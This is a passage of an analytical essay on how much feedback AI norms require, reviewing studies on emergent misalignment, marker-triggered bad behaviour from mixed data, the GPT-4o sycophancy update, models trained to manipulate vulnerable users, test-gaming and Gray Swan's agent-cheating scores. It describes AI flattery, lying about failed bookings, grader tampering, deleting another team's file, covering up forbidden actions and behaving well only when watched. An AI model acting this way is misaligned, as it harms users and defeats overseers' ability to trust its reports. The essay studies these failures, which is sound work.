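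This is probably not the whole explanation. Kutasov and colleagues reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% by training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems, followed by general conversation data. In a related experiment, the advantage from such documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Their documents discussed principles at length, whereas OpenAI's showed AI systems choosing between two actions. The models and the later training also differed, and nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

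In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, judged that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team investigates cases in which Claude has misbehaved, so it may see more failures than successes, but those failures are important evidence. According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had scored perfectly on the blackmail test, yet Lindsey mentions misbehaviour by Claude and other AI systems that included cyberattacks on real targets and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

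### Small data that spreads bad behaviour

Bad behaviour can spread from a small dataset too. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. The effect disappeared when the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a security class. The code was equally insecure in both cases, but only the first dataset suggested an assistant willing to harm its users. As with the cheeses, the model's learning depended on which explanation best fitted the examples.

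Later work suggests why so few examples can be enough. Studies reviewed by Jagadeesh and colleagues found patterns of activity inside models that correspond to toxic characters, and strengthening those patterns increased misbehaviour on many tasks. A model that learned many kinds of character in pretraining may need only a little evidence about which one to play. Betley and colleagues found a harmless effect of the same kind with an even smaller dataset. Training GPT-4.1 to answer questions with any of 208 obsolete names for American birds made it adopt a nineteenth-century manner on other subjects.

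Jagadeesh and colleagues tried to reproduce the spread of bad behaviour by training models to give dangerous medical advice. The score on general questions about alignment fell by 0.46 for an ordinary model, but by only 0.07 for one that had first been rewarded for good behaviour. The ordinary model had not yet had any reinforcement learning, so the experiment does not show whether rewarding good behaviour in particular caused the smaller drop.

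Developers can reduce the harm from random label errors by mixing the mislabeled examples with many correctly labeled ones. By the earlier multiplier for random errors, a learner needs about 1.23 times as much data if 5% of labels are wrong, but only about 1.04 times as much if 1% are.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where the opposite happened. Their bad examples all shared a marker, such as a name in the prompt. Training on these examples alone had little or no effect on how the model behaved elsewhere. Adding clean examples of the same task without the marker made the model show the unwanted behaviour on unrelated tasks whenever the marker appeared. With the total number of examples fixed, the effect was strongest at intermediate shares of bad data and nearly absent when all the data was bad.

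A similar mixture could mislead the care robot. Suppose it plays music on 100 evenings when a certain visitor is present, and someone complains every time. The robot may conclude that people dislike music. It then plays music on 900 evenings when the visitor is absent, and nobody complains. Only 10% of the musical evenings have now led to complaints, but the robot has much better evidence that the complaints depend on the visitor. It may then expect complaints about anything it does when he is there.

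Clarke and colleagues suggest that models learn in much the same way. A model trained only on bad examples links the behaviour to the task, so the behaviour does not appear elsewhere. When clean examples of the task are added, the task no longer reliably predicts the behaviour, so the model links it to the marker instead, and the marker can appear in any conversation. Bad examples with a common marker form a consistent pattern, which the good examples make easier to learn. Reasoning by the share of bad examples misses this because it treats them as random errors that good examples outweigh.

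The effect required a minimum number of bad examples, and unrelated clean data did not produce it. In the experiment with harmful behaviour, the rate of misaligned answers rose from about 7% to 16%, a much smaller increase than in some of the harmless experiments. Still, a developer could test a suspicious batch of data by itself, find nothing wrong, and get a different result after mixing it with the rest of the data.

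### How far the tests reached

| Study | Who wrote the training data | A test far from the training | Result on that test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude, guided by the constitution | Automated audit | Better after advice, but not after near-copies |
| Li and colleagues | Synthetic documents and conversations, guided by the researchers' specs | An email agent facing replacement | Much better |
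| Jagadeesh and colleagues | A language model, given traits and fields | Programming, after training on health | Better, though cheating remained common |
| OpenAI | Synthetic documents from an earlier study | Agents with a chance to cheat or deceive | No significant difference |

The training data in all four studies was largely synthetic, so its size is a poor measure of how much human feedback the models needed. People mainly wrote the constitution, the specs and the traits, and decided which versions of the data to keep. Hilton had thought a similar division of work possible. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite an earlier study in which even the principle "do what's best for humanity" partly generalised beyond a handwritten list of problems.

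"Out of distribution" can describe tests that are close to the training data or very far from it. The essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* illustrates this with a system that learns to recognise forks. If the system has seen forks with three and five tines, a four-tined fork is new but lies between familiar cases. A six-tined fork goes beyond them in one respect, and a two-tined wooden fork seen from below differs in several. By this standard, a new blackmail story is close to the near-copies. Moving from advice to action changes the model's role but keeps many of the same ethical questions, and moving from health to programming changes the subject but may still test honesty. None of these experiments gave a model control over anything important in the world, a situation the essay places far beyond ordinary chatbot training.

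Much of the evidence also depends on automated graders, and Kutasov and colleagues found one that graded badly. When they selected near-copies with the reward model from Anthropic's usual RLHF, training on the selected examples worked even worse than training on the first set, which had lowered misbehaviour only to 15%. They think the reward model was poor at recognising good behaviour in these dilemmas. The advice data could have a similar problem, because Claude both wrote and revised the answers. If Claude misunderstands part of the constitution, its answers can contain the same mistake, and a grader based on a similar model may score those answers highly. For some of their health tests, Jagadeesh and colleagues used criteria written by doctors, which provide a partly independent check.

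Some graders look for deception by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, as in one of OpenAI's tests on real conversations. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. Such a grader could give a newer model a better score simply because less of its reasoning is visible.

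## Observation: norms in deployed systems

The experiments on whether trained values carry over mostly used synthetic data and automated graders. Users of a deployed chatbot will rate answers for free, so a developer can collect far more ratings than most experiments use. In April 2025, OpenAI added such ratings to its training and released a model that flattered people.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered its users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version,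 which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. But reinforcement learning trains a model to maximize its reward, and OpenAI's reward combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. It also included changes to memory and fresher data.

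OpenAI did not say how many ratings it used, but its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put the number of weekly users at 500 million. If one in a thousand rated a single answer each week, OpenAI would collect 500,000 labels a week, more than the 300,000 comparisons in Aouad and colleagues' largest experiments. A thumbs-up shows that somebody liked an answer when they read it. A million of them measure this very precisely, but don't show whether the answer was honest or helped the person. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* conceded that the update focused too much on short-term feedback.

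According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. To see how this could happen, suppose in an invented example that a flattering answer scores 1 point less than a frank one on the main signal and 2 points more on user ratings. The flattering answer gets the higher combined score once the main signal has less than two-thirds of the weight. If that signal starts with 80% and each of three changes takes away 6 percentage points, any two of them leave it with 68%, and the frank answer still scores higher. All three leave it with 62%, and training starts to favour flattery.

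The causes are less certain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It wrote that the changes "may have" combined in this way and that user ratings "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect. Its account does not include the obvious test, a comparison with a version that had the other changes but not the ratings. So plentiful feedback did not prevent an unwanted norm and probably helped to teach it, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

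OpenAI's pre-launch checks missed the problem for different reasons. The standard behaviour tests looked good, but none of the tests used to approve launches tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, which tries a new version on a small number of users, people seemed to like the model. That test used ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which are much the same kind of evidence as the new training signal, so a larger A/B test would probably have given the same wrong result with more confidence. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI launched anyway because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would block future launches over such behaviour, even when the metrics look good.

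### Simulated users who reward manipulation

A few months earlier, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had studied training on user ratings in isolation. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and had language models play the users. In each round, they trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then collected new conversations from the updated model. They continued until the ratings stopped rising. They trained with KTO, which can use single thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, whereas DPO needs pairs of answers.

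There were about 128,000 opening prompts in four settings.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish | Encourage the wish |
| Booking travel with a faulty tool | Not mentioning the fault | Claim that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice about a risky choice | The user taking the risk and enjoying it | Leave out the drawbacks |
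| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although it often went directly against the model's earlier training.

Most real people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging a drug habit, so Williams and colleagues varied the share of users in the therapy setting who gave such rewards. When only 2% rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and behave properly with everyone else. It could identify those users from background information in the prompt, which hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The effect persisted when the researchers removed that hint.

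The earlier multiplier for random label errors implies that a learner with 2% of its labels wrong needs only about 9% more data. But the wrong ratings here did not average out, because they came from recognisable users. As with the marked examples in Clarke and colleagues' experiments, the good ratings from everyone else made it easier to learn where the exception applied. More feedback from the same mix of users would sharpen the distinction between those users and everyone else.

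The usual safeguards did little to help. When 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the trained model scored the same as the original on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing in standard safety data, up to 75% of the total, barely reduced the harm but improved the test scores. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying and started discouraging people from booking, which is harder to detect.

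Williams and colleagues demonstrated the incentive that Carroll and colleagues described in theory with dynamic-reward decision processes. They did not measure how many real people would reward manipulation, and they concede that the users in the risky-choice setting are unrealistic. Models of up to 27 billion parameters behaved similarly, so the first model's small size probably does not explain its behavior. The simulation isolates a cause, which OpenAI's account cannot do, but OpenAI's case involved real users. The flattery in that case was also easier to notice because it was not confined to one user in fifty.

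### Rules that change on a known date

OpenAI could go back to an earlier model because the norm against flattery had not changed. But an advertising platform often has to enforce a rule against something nobody had thought of a month before. Krause and Chang's expert labels reduced the number of examples needed to retrain a model for this kind of work, and another approach avoids retraining.

*Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system based on retrieval. Such systems generally store judged examples, look up the ones most similar to each new ad, and give them to a language model along with the ad. Reviewers enforce a new rule by adding examples of the violation to the store, without changing the model. Google's version also supplies reasoning to help with the classification. The paper reports that the system generalises better than traditional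 classifiers and can enforce new kinds of violation in "O(1) days", meaning a number of days that stays within some fixed limit.

When a company changes a policy, it knows the date and usually knows which old examples no longer apply, so it can delete those and keep the rest, however old. This avoids much of the difficulty that drifting preferences cause.

But a stored example affects only ads that resemble it, so a broad change of policy may need many examples. In *Zero-Shot Image Moderation in Google Ads with LLM-Assisted Textual Descriptions*, Luo, Qiao and colleagues (2024) have people write descriptions of forbidden images. A model represents images and text in the same numerical form, so the system can match an image to a description without a large set of labelled images. People can then change a rule by rewriting its description. Both systems rely on models that can already recognise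 much of what ads contain, and both need someone to have decided what the rule is. A system that enforces a new rule quickly may also still miss many violations.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a developer tests a system n times and sees no violations of a norm. If the true rate of violations is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn equals ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. With 95% confidence, therefore,

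violation rate ≤ 3/n

The developer is checking one finished system instead of choosing among many, so this is the finite-class bound for a class with a single rule. The last column of the table assumes 500 million conversations a week, one for each weekly user OpenAI reported in 2025.

| Rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Violations a week at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 60 | 25 million |
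| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 500,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 500 |

One violation raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the developer would need 4.7 million trials to show a rate below one in a million.

A developer may be able to run three million automated trials, but the trials have to be independent. If the developer writes 3,000 scenarios and runs each a thousand times, and the model always does the same thing in the same scenario, the three million trials provide only as much evidence as 3,000, and the limit is one in a thousand.

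The trials also have to resemble use. If the test leaves out a share s of what people do with the system, the most that a clean record can establish is

violation rate ≤ 3/n + s

and no number of trials reduces s. Williams and colleagues' model shows how much this matters. If it always misbehaved with the vulnerable 2% of users, 150 conversations drawn at random from all users would have a 95% chance of revealing the problem. A test without such users could run three million times and find nothing, while the rate in use was 2%, or 20,000 times the apparent limit.

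A similar failure occurs when a model behaves differently during tests. Suppose a care robot breaks a norm only when it detects no manager in the room, and it detects the manager in 99% of tests. Of three million clean tests, only 30,000 then show how it behaves when it detects no manager, so the upper limit on its violation rate is one in 10,000 unsupervised evenings. If the robot detects the manager in every test, the tests put no limit on how often it breaks the norm when unsupervised. Developers seldom know how often a model can tell it is being tested. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game the alignment tests the companies report.

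Somebody also has to notice each violation. NIST, the US standards agency, used a tool to search records of AI agents' work for cheating, and warns that the tool may have missed some cases. If a checker misses a fifth of violations, the limit rises to 3.75/n.

### Measuring rare violations at Pinterest

Sampling from real use removes the gap between test and use. It takes many labels when violations are rare, because nearly all of them go to cases that break no rule. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, explain how the image-sharing site Pinterest deals with this when estimating the share of each day's views that go to content that breaks a policy.

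The system is more likely to pick items that people viewed often and that an existing safety model scores as risky. It corrects for this by weighting each item by one divided by its chance of selection, so an item fifty times as likely to be picked as another counts a fiftieth as much. The safety model's score affects which items the system checks but not the verdict on them, and every item that people viewed has some chance of selection.

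This simplified example uses invented numbers. A site has a million images with one view each, and 1,000 of the images break a policy. The safety model flags 10,000 images. The company can label 10,000 images in all, and it draws half of each weighted sample from the flagged images and half from the rest.

| Sample | Violations found, on average | Approximate 95% margin on the estimate of 1,000 |
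|---|---|---|
| Random | 10 | ±62% |
| Weighted, with 80% of violations among the flagged images | 401 | ±39% |
| Weighted, with 99% of violations among the flagged images | 495 | ±10% |

In the second row, the sample contains forty times as many violations as a random one, but the margin shrinks by only about a third. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged images, where the company expects to find one violation that represents 198. The number of violations in a dataset can therefore greatly overstate how much we can learn from it about their rate.

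At Pinterest, weighted sampling raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 for three policies. The site labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each policy. It can typically detect a weekly change of 6.5% in one policy's violation rate with 100,000 labels, and of 5% in another's with 10,000. The measure is more sensitive for the policy with fewer labels because the policies differ in how common violations are and in how well the safety model recognises them.

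A language model supplies the labels, and experts and other human reviewers check its work. Dobi and colleagues give the standard formula for the effect of its mistakes:

measured rate = f + (r − f) × true rate

where r is the share of violations that the model catches and f is the share of innocent items that it wrongly flags. This is Diochnos's formula for label noise with separate rates for the two kinds of error. If the true rate is 0.1%, r is 90% and f is 0.5%, the measured rate is about 0.59%, nearly six times too high. The formula can be run backwards to recover the true rate, but at rates this low a small error in f ruins the answer.

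Dobi and colleagues say that, for many policies, day-to-day variation comes less from sampling error than from changes in topics and in how the labeller interprets the policy. When the labeller's judgement is the main problem, they recommend better instructions and human checks rather than more labels. Because policies also change, the team sometimes relabels old items under the current rules to keep the figures comparable.

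### Gray Swan's test of cheating

Pinterest measures what its users see, but most public figures on AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, come from staged tests. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of such tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It includes a score for cheating on ordinary tasks, which is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

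Faisal (2026) describes the design in more detail in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8%. The rate was 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, between 8.0% and 19.5% for Google's Gemini 4 models, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

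The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance, since every model faced the same scenarios. Smaller differences are less reliable. The 95% interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it could cheat about as rarely as the best OpenAI models or ten times as often. If agents always did the same thing in the same scenario, even a model that never cheated in 25 scenarios could have a true cheating rate as high as about 12%.

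That limit would also apply only to tasks like these. Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios rather than drawing them at random from people's work, so a score of 0.8% doesn't mean an agent cheats on 0.8% of the jobs its owner gives it. The real rate could be lower if most jobs offer no tempting shortcut, or higher if they offer shortcuts the researchers didn't think of. The score also combines several norms, and an agent that never tampers with a scoring program may still delete other people's files.

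Gray Swan keeps the test items private, so a model is less likely to have learned the answers in training. A model might still recognise that it is being tested, or behave well only because it failed to find the shortcut. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that both human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable at spotting cheating, and plants known shortcuts in tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one.

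Agents also cheat more when they see other agents cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and the share reached 94% when the record showed that the cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A model that rarely cheats when tested alone could therefore cheat much more in a team. The subject of a task may also affect how often a model breaks rules. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor broke the rules of simulated cybersecurity tests more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

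### Why use seldom reveals the effect of more data

Observation can uncover failures that nobody thought to test for. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving. The largest category is overeagerness, with 1,566 reports, while reward hacking accounts for 217. A developer who tested only for reward hacking would miss most of what these users complained about. However, the reports are unverified, and they can't show how often agents misbehave because nobody counted the times when nothing went wrong. The number of complaints may not even rise and fall with the rate of failures. At Pinterest, the estimated share of views that went to violating content correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

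The amount of feedback a norm requires is even harder to infer from deployed systems, because other things vary along with the feedback. OpenAI changed several things at once in April 2025. The models in Gray Swan's ranking differ in size, pretraining, reinforcement learning and feedback, and the ranking does not include how much feedback each one had. Even a full set of counts could mislead, because developers have reason to collect the most feedback where a system behaves worst. In the care home, the robot with the most corrections may have received them because it behaved worst, and someone comparing robots could wrongly conclude that corrections cause bad behaviour.

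Vaid could identify a cause because some of the experiments changed only the label on a teammate's cheat, from "rejected" to "accepted". A developer could test the effect of data quantity in a similar way by training copies of one model on 10,000, 100,000 and a million ratings, keeping everything else the same, and assigning users to the copies at random. Companies already run A/B tests, so this is feasible, but it would mean giving some people a version that might treat them badly. The developer would also have to judge the copies by something other than users' ratings, since the flattering GPT-4o did well on those.
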